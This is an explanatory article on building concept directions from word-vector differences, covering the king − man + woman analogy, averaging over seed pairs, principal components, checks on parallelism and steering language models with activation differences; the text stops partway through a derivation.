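# Concept directions from word differences: the king − man + woman analogy, Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, and how far either can be trusted

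## Words as vectors and concepts as directions

A word vector is a list of numbers that a computer program uses to represent a word. Programs learn these vectors from large amounts of text, and words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors. Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *woman* gives roughly the same result as subtracting *king* from *queen*, as if both subtractions had isolated the difference between female and male. A researcher can treat such a difference as a concept direction for gender, and can use the same method for royalty, tense or sentiment. The researcher can then measure how strongly a word expresses the concept. In a language model, the researcher can also add the direction to the model's internal vectors while it runs to change what it writes, which is called steering.

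### Vectors from neighbouring words

The learning relies on an observation linguists made in the 1950s that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with *ongchoi*, a word few English readers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic, goes well over rice and has leaves that come in salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear near the same words.

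The crudest way to turn this into numbers is to count. A program goes through a collection of text and tallies, for each word, how often every other word appears within a few words of it. Here are three columns of such a count, which Jurafsky and Martin take from Wikipedia:

| | *pie* | *data* | *computer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cherry* | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| *digital* | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| *information* | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

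Each row is a vector, and even three columns are enough to put *information* near *digital* and far from *cherry*. A full count vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and most entries are zero.

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) replaced counting with prediction in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. Skip-gram, one of the two algorithms in their word2vec software, starts by giving every word a random vector and then works through the text. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam, a" supplies four real neighbours for *apricot*, and the program draws some false neighbours, such as *aardvark*, at random. It then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the vector for *apricot* lines up better with the vectors of its real neighbours and worse with those of the false ones. Words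 that appear near the same neighbours receive similar adjustments, so their vectors become more alike.

The result is a table with one row of 50 to 1,000 numbers per word. GloVe (short for Global Vectors), the other widely used method, builds the same kind of table from counts over the whole text collection. Both methods produce static embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector whatever the context. *Mouse*, for example, has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device.

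### Length, dot product, cosine and projection

Take two invented vectors with two coordinates each, v = (3, 4) and w = (4, 3). The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so v has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and so does w. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results: v · w = 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. It grows when two vectors have large values in the same places, but it also grows when either vector is simply long, and in count tables frequent words have long vectors. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing it out:

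cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|) = 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they point in opposite directions. In the Wikipedia counts above, *information* has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*.

The projection of v onto w is the part of v that lies along w. To find it, we divide w by its length, which gives the unit vector u = (0.8, 0.6), with the same direction as w and length 1. The dot product v · u = 4.8 is the distance that v extends in that direction, and the projection is 4.8 × u = (3.84, 2.88). Subtracting the projection from v leaves (−0.84, 1.12), which is perpendicular to w. Gram-Schmidt, the standard procedure for making several directions perpendicular, repeats this subtraction.

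### Three places to find a word vector in a language model

A language model also begins with a table of vectors, but it changes those vectors a great deal afterwards. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. We can follow the last token, *bank*, in an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a sentence about someone who walks along a pond and notices a tree along the bank.

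The model looks up *bank* in its embedding matrix and retrieves a fixed vector, the token embedding. At this stage *bank* has the same entry that it would have in a sentence about money. The vector, together with information about the token's position, then goes through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more depending on the model. Each layer adds something to it. In the notation of a course at Northeastern University, the first layer computes

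x₁ = x₀ + attention₁(x₀) + MLP₁(x₀)

where x₀ is the token embedding. The attention term brings in a weighted mixture of vectors from earlier positions, which is how *pond* comes to affect *bank*. The MLP term is a small neural network that works on each position separately. The running total after any layer is a hidden state, and unlike the token embedding it depends on the text so far.

In a model that processes text from left to right, the hidden state at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin also discuss a chicken that didn't cross the road because *it* was too tired, or because *it* was too wide. *It* refers to the chicken in the first case and the road in the second, but the model has the same hidden state at *it* in both, because *tired* and *wide* come later.

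After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the last hidden state with each vector in a second table, the unembedding matrix, which also holds one fixed vector per token. Each dot product is the score for that token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

"The vector for *bank*" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean the token embedding, the unembedding vector, or any of the hidden states at a position where *bank* occurs, and a model with 96 layers produces 96 of those for each occurrence. All of them have the same number of coordinates, so a researcher can subtract one word's vector from another's at any of these places. Whether the differences behave alike from place to place is a matter for experiment. (There is also a nuisance: a word that the model splits into two tokens has no row of its own in either table.)

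### The parallelogram, and who chooses the words

Imagine an embedding with only two coordinates, the first for gender and the second for royalty:

| | gender | royalty |
|---|---|---|
| *man* | −1 | 0 |
| *woman* | 1 | 0 |
| *king* | −1 | 1 |
| *queen* | 1 | 1 |

Then king − man + woman = (−1, 1) − (−1, 0) + (1, 0) = (1, 1), which is exactly *queen*. Subtracting *man* from *king* removes maleness and leaves royalty, and adding *woman* adds femaleness. The four words are the corners of a parallelogram (here a rectangle), since the step from *man* to *woman* is the same arrow, (2, 0), as the step from *king* to *queen*. Dividing that arrow by its length gives a concept direction for gender, (1, 0), which is perpendicular to the royalty direction, (0, 1).

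The example works because it is built so that moving from male to female adds the same amount to a commoner as to a monarch, and each concept has its own coordinate. Neither is guaranteed in a trained embedding. Individually, its few hundred coordinates have no clear meaning, and *queen* differs from *king* in more than gender, since people also write about queen bees and the rock band Queen. With real vectors, king − man + woman lands near *queen* at best, so a program has to search for the closest word. Mikolov and colleagues left the three input words out of that search.

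The method is supervised in the sense that a person picks word pairs, such as *man*–*woman* or *brother*–*sister*, and labels them as examples of gender. These are called seed pairs. The person chooses them after the embeddings have been learned from unlabelled text. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) stress in *Parallelograms revisited* that this training includes no explicit information about relations between words.

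Other methods find directions without any labels. Latent semantic analysis, which dates from around 1990, takes a table of how often each word occurs in each document and computes the dimensions along which the data vary most, typically keeping the first 300. Researchers then have to inspect each dimension and guess what it stands for. With seed pairs, they choose the label first, which is convenient but can hide errors. If the words in each pair also differ in formality or frequency, the direction labelled "gender" will partly reflect those differences too.

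### From animal names to word2vec

The parallelogram model of analogy came from psychology, forty years before word2vec. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) wanted to explain how people complete analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". They proposed that people hold concepts in memory as points in a space, that the ideal answer is the point c + b − a, and that people are more likely to choose an option the closer it is to that point. One of their illustrations resembles the king − man + woman example. It uses a made-up space of kinship terms, in which the ideal answer to "son is to daughter as uncle is to what?" is *aunt*.

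Rumelhart and Abrahamson tested this using coordinates from earlier research by Nancy Henley. She had asked people to rate how different 30 common mammals were from one another, pair by pair, and had turned the ratings into positions in three dimensions, which correspond roughly to size, ferocity and humanness. Rumelhart and Abrahamson gave 35 students 30 analogies about these animals, with four options each. For example, the options for "rat is to pig as goat is to ..." were chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep, and the top-ranked answer was cow. The option nearest the ideal point received 70.9% of first choices, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, and the farthest option received under 5%.

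In a second experiment, Rumelhart and Abrahamson paired different analogies that had nearly the same ideal point. If only the point matters, people should answer both analogies in the same way. They mostly did, although their answers differed somewhat more than chance would explain, and a few pairs accounted for most of the discrepancy. The third experiment showed that people could learn concepts for points that vector arithmetic picked out but that had no word yet. Rumelhart and Abrahamson invented three animals, the *bof*, the *dax* and the *zuk*, assigned each a location in the space, and taught them to 25 people using only analogies. When those people later rated how different each invented animal was from the 30 real ones, their average ratings correlated with the distances in the space at 0.90 or above.

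This is good evidence for a small claim. The space covered only 30 animals, its coordinates came from people's own similarity judgements, and in the first experiment the experimenters chose four options at increasing distances from the ideal point. Finding the right word among all the words of a language is much harder. According to Peterson and colleagues, psychologists paid the model little attention for decades afterwards. One exception, a 1993 study of analogies about occupations, found that the simpler rule of choosing an answer close to one of the words in the question predicted people's choices better than the model did.

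The revival came from engineering work by Mikolov and colleagues, who could learn vectors from 1.6 billion words of text in less than a day and used a vocabulary of one million words for their larger experiments. They credited an earlier paper with finding that king − man + woman comes out closest to *queen*, called the result somewhat surprising, and designed their new models to preserve such regularities. The follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), added Madrid − Spain + France, which comes out closer to *Paris* than to any other word. Nobody had trained these vectors on analogies or asked Henley's raters about analogies. In both cases the parallelograms were a by-product of arranging words by similarity.

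Psychologists then returned to the original question with the new vectors and got mixed results. Peterson and colleagues collected thousands of human completions and found that the parallelogram was fairly good at predicting the most popular answer, but closeness to the words in the question better predicted the full spread of answers. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave the same problems to six language models. Human judges rated the completions from five of the models higher than those from people, though by less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. The models' answers also fitted the parallelogram more closely. The models' advantage came mainly from the many weak answers that people give, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers. The study supports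 the parallelogram as a description of good analogies, but because it measured the parallelograms in GloVe vectors, it leaves open whether a language model computes anything similar in its hidden states.

Concept directions are hard to trust because a pattern in a model's answers doesn't establish a mechanism inside the model. Subtracting two word vectors and labelling the result "gender" doesn't show that the direction represents gender. If the gender and royalty directions overlap, a researcher can make them perpendicular, but this may not separate the two concepts.

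## Building a concept direction from word pairs

The simplest concept direction comes from one pair of words, as in the parallelogram example:

g = (woman − man) / |woman − man|

Subtraction cancels what the two vectors share, such as the fact that both words refer to adult humans. It keeps all their differences, and gender is only one of them. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues noted in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that people also use *man* as an exclamation ("oh man!"), as a verb ("man the station") and for people of either sex. *Woman* has no matching uses, so woman − man includes the absence of these uses as well as femaleness.

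Other pairs also differ in more than the intended concept. *Grandfather* can be a verb meaning to exempt something from a new rule, a sense *grandmother* lacks. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) gives the example of *king* and *queen*, where the step from the first to the second could stand for male to female, words in k to words in q, or one playing card to the next one down. Differences in formality and frequency can affect the direction too. When Bolukbasi and colleagues needed a single pair, they chose *she* and *he*, which are frequent and have few other senses.

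### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The usual remedy is to average over many pairs. Suppose that each difference vector has three parts:

dᵢ = c + b + eᵢ

Here c is the concept, b is a bias that all the pairs share, and eᵢ is noise peculiar to pair i, such as the regulatory sense of *grandfather*. The average of n differences is

(1/n) Σ dᵢ = c + b + (1/n) Σ eᵢ

Noise from different pairs points in unrelated directions and partly cancels. If each noise vector has length σ, the average of n of them has an expected squared length of σ²/n, so a typical length of σ/√n. The bias b doesn't shrink at all. Take a concept part of length 1, a shared bias of length 0.5 and noise of length 3 in each pair, all perpendicular to one another:

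| Pairs averaged | Concept | Shared bias | Noise | Cosine of the average with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| no limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.89 |

Nine pairs do far better than one, but adding more pairs of the same kind never brings the direction closer than about 27 degrees to the concept. If the female word is rarer in every pair, a thousand more such pairs will only give a more precise estimate of the mixture of gender and rarity. Adding pairs in which the female word is more common would help, because frequency would then be noise rather than a bias shared by every pair.

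Dividing the average difference by its length gives the concept direction. The average difference equals the mean of the female vectors minus the mean of the male vectors, so it is the same however we pair the words. The pairing does matter if researchers first divide each difference by its own length, as many do to stop one unusually long difference from dominating the average.

### The first principal component

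Bolukbasi and colleagues combined their pairs differently. They worked with word2vec vectors of 300 coordinates, trained on Google News, and ten pairs: *she–he*, *her–his*, *woman–man*, *Mary–John*, *herself–himself*, *daughter–son*, *mother–father*, *gal–guy*, *girl–boy* and *female–male*. Their gender direction is the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the unit vector u that makes

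(d₁ · u)² + (d₂ · u)² + … + (d₁₀ · u)²

as large as possible. In other words, it is the line along which the differences extend furthest in total. With each difference scaled to length 1, this one component accounted for most of the variation among the ten. When they drew ten random vectors instead, the share fell off gradually from one component to the next, with no clear winner. So the ten pairs do have something in common.

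The details of the calculation are easy to get wrong. Principal component software normally subtracts the average of its inputs first. Ten differences that all run from male to female have an average that is roughly the gender direction, so this step would throw away the thing we are looking for. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the midpoint of each pair from its two words instead, which leaves half of the difference pointing each way:

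C = Σᵢ Σ_w (w − μᵢ)ᵀ(w − μᵢ) / 2

where w runs over the two words of pair i, written as row vectors, and μᵢ is their midpoint. This works out as a quarter of the sum of dᵢᵀdᵢ, and a singular value decomposition of C (a standard matrix factorisation) yields the component. Squaring also discards the sign, so the calculation doesn't determine which end is female. Someone has to check.

A test with crowdworkers checked whether the pairs matched people's idea of gender. The crowdworkers suggested words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and words that fit a gender stereotype, such as *sewing* and *football*. The test used the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions from each list. A word counted as female if its vector lay closer to the female word of a pair than to the male word.

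| Pair | Correct, gendered by definition | Correct, stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| *she–he* | 92% | 89% |
| *daughter–son* | 93% | 91% |
| *woman–man* | 90% | 83% |
| *female–male* | 84% | 75% |
| *Mary–John* | 75% | 87% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues take the high scores as evidence that the pairs capture the intuitive notion of gender. The second column shows that the pairs also capture stereotypes. *She–he* sorts stereotypes almost as well as definitions, and *Mary–John* sorts stereotypes better than definitions. This is useful for measuring stereotypes, as they did, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a direction for grammatical or biological gender only, because averaging the pairs preserves a bias they share.

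Zero on such a scale is not a neutral point. *Male* and *female* both fall on the female side of the gender direction, with *female* further along. A speculative explanation is that people write *male* mostly where it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". The direction is at least not specific to one algorithm, since the rankings of occupations along *she–he* in word2vec and in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages correlated at 0.81.

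### The weights of a linear classifier

A researcher can also train a program to separate female words from male ones and use what it learns. Logistic regression, a common choice, estimates the probability that a vector x belongs to the female group as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + k)))

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant k to fit the labelled examples. The vector w, divided by its length, is the concept direction.

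The direction w separates the groups most reliably, whereas the difference of means is the displacement between them, and the two can point in quite different directions. Linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of logistic regression, gives w explicitly as proportional to Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the group means and Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. If the means differ by (1, 0), and within each group the two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, then w is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from the difference of means. The second coordinate gets a large weight, even though its mean is the same in both groups, because its noise is correlated with the noise in the first coordinate, and subtracting a multiple of it cancels some of that noise.

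That works very well for classification but may be bad for steering, since adding w to a vector changes a coordinate that has nothing to do with the concept. Nguyen and Leng's review of steering methods describes a result consistent with this. In an earlier study of truthfulness, classifier weights steered a model significantly worse than averaged differences did.

Trained classifiers can recover how two words are related from a language model's hidden states, even though the words' cosine similarity is a poor guide to the relation. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found this for synonyms, antonyms and random pairs in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. The classifiers used sentence prompts, which the cosine measurements left out, so the comparison isn't quite like for like.

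### Many axes at once

Each of these constructions gives one direction. *The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) re-expressed whole word vectors using pairs of opposites, such as *hot–cold* and *soft–hard*. The idea comes from the semantic differential, a survey technique in which people place a word between two poles, such as *rivalry* and *friendship*. *SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) had already characterised words using many such axes, but POLAR treats the axes as a new coordinate system, so it must be possible to reconstruct a word's vector from its coordinates.

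In symbols, each pair of opposites gives an axis aⱼ, the difference between its two word vectors, and the new coordinates e₁, e₂, … of a word v must satisfy

e₁a₁ + e₂a₂ + … + e_N a_N = v

POLAR's axes don't have to be perpendicular, so a word's coordinate on an axis can differ from its projection onto that axis. For example, if a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 1), projecting v onto each axis separately gives 1 and 1.4. Solving POLAR's equation gives e₁ = 0.25 and e₂ = 1.25, since 0.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 1). The first coordinate is only 0.25 because the second axis points partly in the same direction as the first, and its term supplies the other 0.75. Adding or removing an axis can therefore change a word's scores on all the others.

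Mathew and colleagues used 1,468 antonym pairs as axes for embeddings with 300 coordinates. With more axes than coordinates, the equation has infinitely many solutions, so they used the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which picks the solution whose coordinates have the smallest sum of squares. When the number of axes is close to 300, the axes only just span the space and some are nearly combinations of the others, so tiny differences between them produce huge coordinates that cancel. They called the results in this region meaningless and left them out of their plots.

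On most practical tasks the new coordinates did about as well as the old ones. For word2vec, accuracy on word analogies fell from 0.740 to 0.704, while accuracy at separating posts about atheism from posts about Christianity rose from 0.812 to 0.849. These scores are weak evidence that the axes measure what their labels suggest. If 1,468 axes span a 300-dimensional space, the new coordinates determine the original vector, and almost any set of that many axes would preserve the information, however they were labelled.

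A test with human judges checks the labels more directly. For each of 100 words, three annotators saw ten axes, the five with the largest POLAR coordinates and five from the lower half, and picked the five that best described the word. Their top choice was among POLAR's five for 88% of words, against 50% by chance. All five of their choices matched POLAR's for 9% of words, against 0.5% by chance. The annotators agreed with each other on only two or three axes per word, so much of the remaining disagreement with POLAR may be a matter of taste. Some axes look odd until one remembers a word's other senses. The top five for *apple*, which is also the name of a company, include *mobile–stationary* and *company–loneliness*.

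### How parallel the differences are

Averaging the differences for a relation assumes that they share a direction. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured how far this holds for the Google News vectors. They used a published test set of forty relations, each with up to fifty word pairs. The relations were of four types: inflectional (singular to plural), derivational (adding a prefix or suffix), encyclopedic (country to capital, animal to sound) and lexicographic (synonyms, antonyms). For each relation, they averaged the cosine between every two difference vectors.

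| | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Mean cosine, mismatched categories of the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Pairing consistency (0.5 is chance) | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

Even the best figure, 0.295, corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so two differences from the same relation are much closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

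Difference vectors that are only weakly parallel can still have a well-defined mean. In the worked example above, two difference vectors have an expected cosine of 1.25 / 10.25, or about 0.12, but the average of a hundred of them has a cosine of 0.86 with the concept. However, the shared bias also contributes to that 0.12, so we can't tell from the cosine what the differences have in common.

Fournier and colleagues shuffled the pairs by keeping the first words in place and reassigning the second ones, so that *France* might go with *Beijing* and *China* with *Paris*. For encyclopedic relations, this lowered the mean cosine only from 0.198 to 0.170. Countries occupy one region of the embedding and capitals another, so any vector from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction. Pairing first words from one relation with second words from a different one gave a mean cosine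 of 0.260, higher than for the true pairs. When they drew both words of every pair at random, the mean cosine was zero.

Pairing consistency is the chance that a cosine picked from the true pairs is higher than one picked from the shuffled pairs, so it isolates the part of the similarity that depends on correct matching. On this measure, the embedding represents plurals and verb endings as a regular step, while the direction from countries to capitals is mostly a direction from country names to city names. Fournier and colleagues repeated the measurement on other embeddings. GloVe's results were similar. GPT-2's token embeddings were much weaker on inflection (mean cosine 0.097, consistency 0.651) but stronger than word2vec on derivation (0.270 and 0.732). No embedding they tested had a consistency above 0.552 on lexicographic relations.

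I wouldn't read the near-zero lexicographic figures as a verdict on opposites as seed pairs, though.

*Hot–cold* and *up–down* are both antonyms, but they are opposites in different respects, so there is no reason for their differences to be parallel. The differences are closer to parallel when the pairs are chosen for a single concept. Cultural Cartography's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a software tutorial, takes eight pairs for softness against hardness, including *supple–tough* and *fluffy–firm*, and measures how well each difference lines up with the rest. The average score is 0.17, and *soft–hard* scores 0.30.

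Perhaps the differences are parallel in some smaller part of the space, with clutter elsewhere hiding it. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) reports that word pairs with a common relation lie in a subspace with few dimensions, and uses that subspace to discover new facts. For a language model there is also a theoretical reason to look at subspaces. The model scores tokens by dot products, so for two tokens y₁ and y₀ with unembedding vectors u₁ and u₀, and a last hidden state h,

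log (p(y₁) / p(y₀)) = (u₁ − u₀) · h

Any part of u₁ − u₀ that is perpendicular to every hidden state has no effect on this ratio. *All or None* (2024) proves that two such differences, such as *easy* − *easiest* and *lucky* − *luckiest*, are parallel within a particular subspace exactly when their log-ratios stay proportional for every possible text. Their components outside the subspace can point in any direction. Two differences can therefore have a low cosine in the full space even when their log-ratios are always proportional.

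A high cosine in a fitted subspace is much weaker evidence of a shared relation than a high cosine in the full space. Any two vectors projected onto a line, for example, become parallel or opposite. A subspace fitted to a set of seed pairs will make those pairs look more alike even if they share no real relation, so the increase in cosine is evidence of a relation only if it also appears in pairs that weren't used for fitting.

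### How much depends on the seed pairs

Antoniak and Mimno's *Bad Seeds* (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier work, and the reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear. One set for ugliness contained *fat* and *wrinkled*, and one for domestic work contained *mom*, which builds gender into any measure of whether domestic work is associated with women.

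They then trained word2vec on small collections of text, twenty times per collection on resampled data, and repeated the principal component analysis. With the ten gender pairs and about 9,000 *New York Times* articles from spring 2016, they again found one dominant component. The words at its female end were *herself*, *ms*, *her*, *she* and *pregnant*, and those at its male end were *his*, *himself*, *syndergaard* (Noah Syndergaard, then a New York Mets pitcher), *baseball* and *pitching*. The direction recognisably captures gender, but it also picks up a good deal of sports coverage.

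When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the gender pairs, the dominant component disappeared. But when they shuffled pairs for social class, such as *richest–poorest*, the first component explained more of the variance than it did with the intended pairs. A large first component therefore doesn't guarantee that the pairing captured anything. Antoniak and Mimno also found that seed sets whose average vectors are close together give weaker components, with a correlation of −0.67 between similarity and explained variance in artificially generated sets. Two published lists of names meant to represent Black and white Americans both contained *Harris*, and the resulting direction barely separated the two lists.

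The choice of words can change a study's conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether women are described more negatively in reviews of romance novels or in reviews of history and biography books. They compared six published sets of female words with a list of unpleasant words. The results were consistent across the six sets for the romance reviews but varied widely for the history and biography reviews, so whether the scholar finds a difference between genres depends on which set they use.

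### Checks on a direction

These results suggest some tests, and none of them is expensive.

**Held-out pairs.** A direction always fits the pairs that produced it. Fournier and colleagues derive by how much: if n differences of length 1 have a mean cosine r with one another, their average cosine with their own mean direction is

√(1/n + r(n − 1)/n)

For unrelated differences (r = 0), the average cosine with their mean is 0.14 for fifty pairs and 0.32 for ten. Ten pairs with r = 0.031, the lexicographic figure, would have an average cosine of 0.36 with their mean. That looks respectable, but the expected cosine for a new pair is r divided by 0.36, which is only 0.09. With r = 0.295, the inflectional figure, the cosine falls from 0.60 for the ten pairs to 0.49 for a new one. A report should therefore give the cosine for pairs left out of the calculation of the mean.

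Shuffling the pairs, by re-matching the same words at random, tests whether the individual pairings matter or only the separation between the two groups of words. The mean difference is identical after shuffling, so comparing the directions before and after is uninformative. The test has to compare the cosines of the individual differences, as in pairing consistency. If the shuffled pairs do as well, the direction may still be good for telling countries from capitals, but it won't lead from France to Paris in particular.

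Random word pairs, ideally matched to the seeds in frequency and part of speech, give a baseline for explained variance and cosines. Antoniak and Mimno also recommend comparing several seed sets for the same concept. They ranked the whole vocabulary along each direction, which is how they found the baseball words.

A direction can pass all of these checks and still represent a confound, since a bias shared by every available pair will also appear in the held-out pairs. Detecting such a confound requires evidence from outside the word list. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) combined seed pairs with people's ratings of where words fall on a scale, for properties such as size, danger and formality. The adjusted directions predicted these properties markedly better, especially where seed pairs alone had worked badly.

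### From word pairs to pairs of prompts

The same averaging works on a language model's unembedding vectors. A Spanish-to-English direction is the sum of differences such as *good* − *bueno* and *bad* − *malo*, divided by the length of that sum. This requires each word to be a single token. In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 1% of the dictionary entries in a large multilingual word database meet this condition for most of the models they examined. Averaging the token vectors within a word would lose their order. Google's Gemma 2, for example, splits *admit* into *ad* and *mit*, and the same tokens in reverse make *mitad*, Spanish for "half", so both words would have the same average. Valois and colleagues therefore represent a word as an ordered list of token vectors and average those lists position by position.

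A concept direction can also be built from hidden states. A researcher writes two prompts that differ in the concept, runs the model on both, and subtracts one prompt's hidden states from the other's at a chosen layer. The prompts can be whole sentences, so the method also covers concepts such as truthfulness that no pair of words expresses. Activation Addition, an early version, uses a single pair of prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over a dataset of pairs.

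Nguyen and Leng give this practice a statistical footing with a method they call SAND, for Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences. They scale each difference to length 1, which makes it a point xᵢ on a sphere, and assume that the points scatter around the true concept direction μ with a probability density proportional to exp(κ μ · x), where κ says how tightly they cluster. The most likely μ is the one that maximises μ · (x₁ + … + xₙ), and that is simply the sum of the points divided by its length. So the estimate is the normalised mean again:

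μ̂ ∝ Σ dᵢ / |dᵢ|

In practice, SAND barely differs from the plain mean difference. When Nguyen and Leng computed directions for truthfulness and for utility (which of two scenarios is better for the person in it) in LLaMA-2 models, the two methods gave closely aligned directions, especially from the middle layers onwards. The first principal component was clearly different from both. They compared SAND's accuracy with that of principal components on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers. SAND scored 59.7% and principal components 58.2% on the 7-billion-parameter model, and 71.1% and 69.8% on the 70-billion one. These gains are modest, and the plain mean would probably have achieved much the same, because its direction is so close to SAND's.

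The truthfulness direction came from six questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answers came with the benchmark, and LLaMA-2-Chat-13B wrote the incorrect ones. Any difference in style between the two sources is shared by all the pairs and biases the direction, as rarity does in the gender pairs. More questions of the same kind wouldn't remove this bias.

Nguyen and Leng also tested steering with directions built from single words. They took word lists for male to female, lowercase to uppercase and French to Spanish, put each word into a minimal prompt, and added the resulting directions to the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B on 15 texts where the likeliest next word was *king*. SAND's female direction raised the probability of *queen* relative to *king*, and its uppercase direction did the same for *King*. The principal components shifted both probabilities the wrong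 way, which may be only because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The French-to-Spanish result is harder to explain this way. That direction should not have affected the choice between *king* and *King*, but the principal component made *King* more likely, while SAND's direction had almost no effect.

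## How the king − man + woman calculation picks its answer

To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program has to turn a point in space into a word. The usual procedure is the analogy query, which many papers call 3CosAdd. It has five steps:

1. Divide every word vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
2. Compute y = king − man + woman.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between y and every word in the vocabulary.
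4. Delete *king*, *man* and *woman* from the list of candidates.
5. Return the remaining word with the highest cosine.

Step 4, input exclusion, is easy to overlook. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, gave the king example together with a formula for the search that doesn't mention any exclusion. Mikolov and colleagues put the rule in a parenthesis in the word2vec paper, and *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* does the same. Yet the famous result depends on it. In a blog post for the Netherlands eScience Center, Huber (2019) points out that the word closest to king − man + woman in word2vec is *king*. *Queen* comes second. (Malvina Nissim and colleagues audited other published examples and found that many of them need the exclusion too.)

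### One query as three comparisons

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the query amounts to three ordinary similarity comparisons. For a candidate word x, with all word vectors at length 1,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / |y| = (x · king − x · man + x · woman) / |y|

The length of y is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on the ranking. Each dot product is a cosine, because the vectors have length 1. The query therefore ranks words by

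S(x) = cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

The calculation picks a word that is similar to *king* and *woman* and not similar to *man*. Levy and Goldberg find this description much less puzzling than the arithmetic, although the two are equivalent.

*Word2Vec* (Church, 2016) lists the three cosines for each of the ten best answers to the king query. The table below uses four of them. The paper doesn't list the cosines among the three input words, so these are invented: 0.25 between *king* and *man*, 0.15 between *king* and *woman*, and 0.75 between *man* and *woman*.

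| Word x | cos(x, king) | cos(x, man) | cos(x, woman) | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *king* (partly invented) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| *queen* | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| *monarch* | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| *princess* | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| *kings* | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| *woman* (partly invented) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.40 |
| *man* (partly invented) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

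*King* scores highest because its first term is 1, the maximum, and the other two terms together subtract only 0.10. *Queen* would score higher only if *king*'s similarity to *man* exceeded its similarity to *woman* by more than 0.20. *Woman* also has a term equal to 1, but its similarity to *man* cancels most of that, and *man* has a term equal to −1.

The difference woman − man does change the answer here. *Kings* is closer to *king* than *queen* is, so a search for the nearest neighbour of *king* would return *kings* ahead of *queen*. The two gender terms add 0.15 to the score for *queen* and subtract 0.12 from the score for *kings*, which reverses the order. They are less effective further down the list. Church counts only two of the top ten answers, *queen* and *princess*, as feminine and singular. The others include *crown prince*, *sultan* and *monarchy*. The table labels *Queen Consort*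 masculine, which looks like a mistake, so the correct count may be three.

### How parallel the differences have to be

The same algebra gives a condition for the query to work without exclusion. Write the question as "a is to b as c is to d", so that a, b, c and d are *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*. Then

S(d) − S(c) = (b − a) · (d − c) − (1 − cos(c, d))

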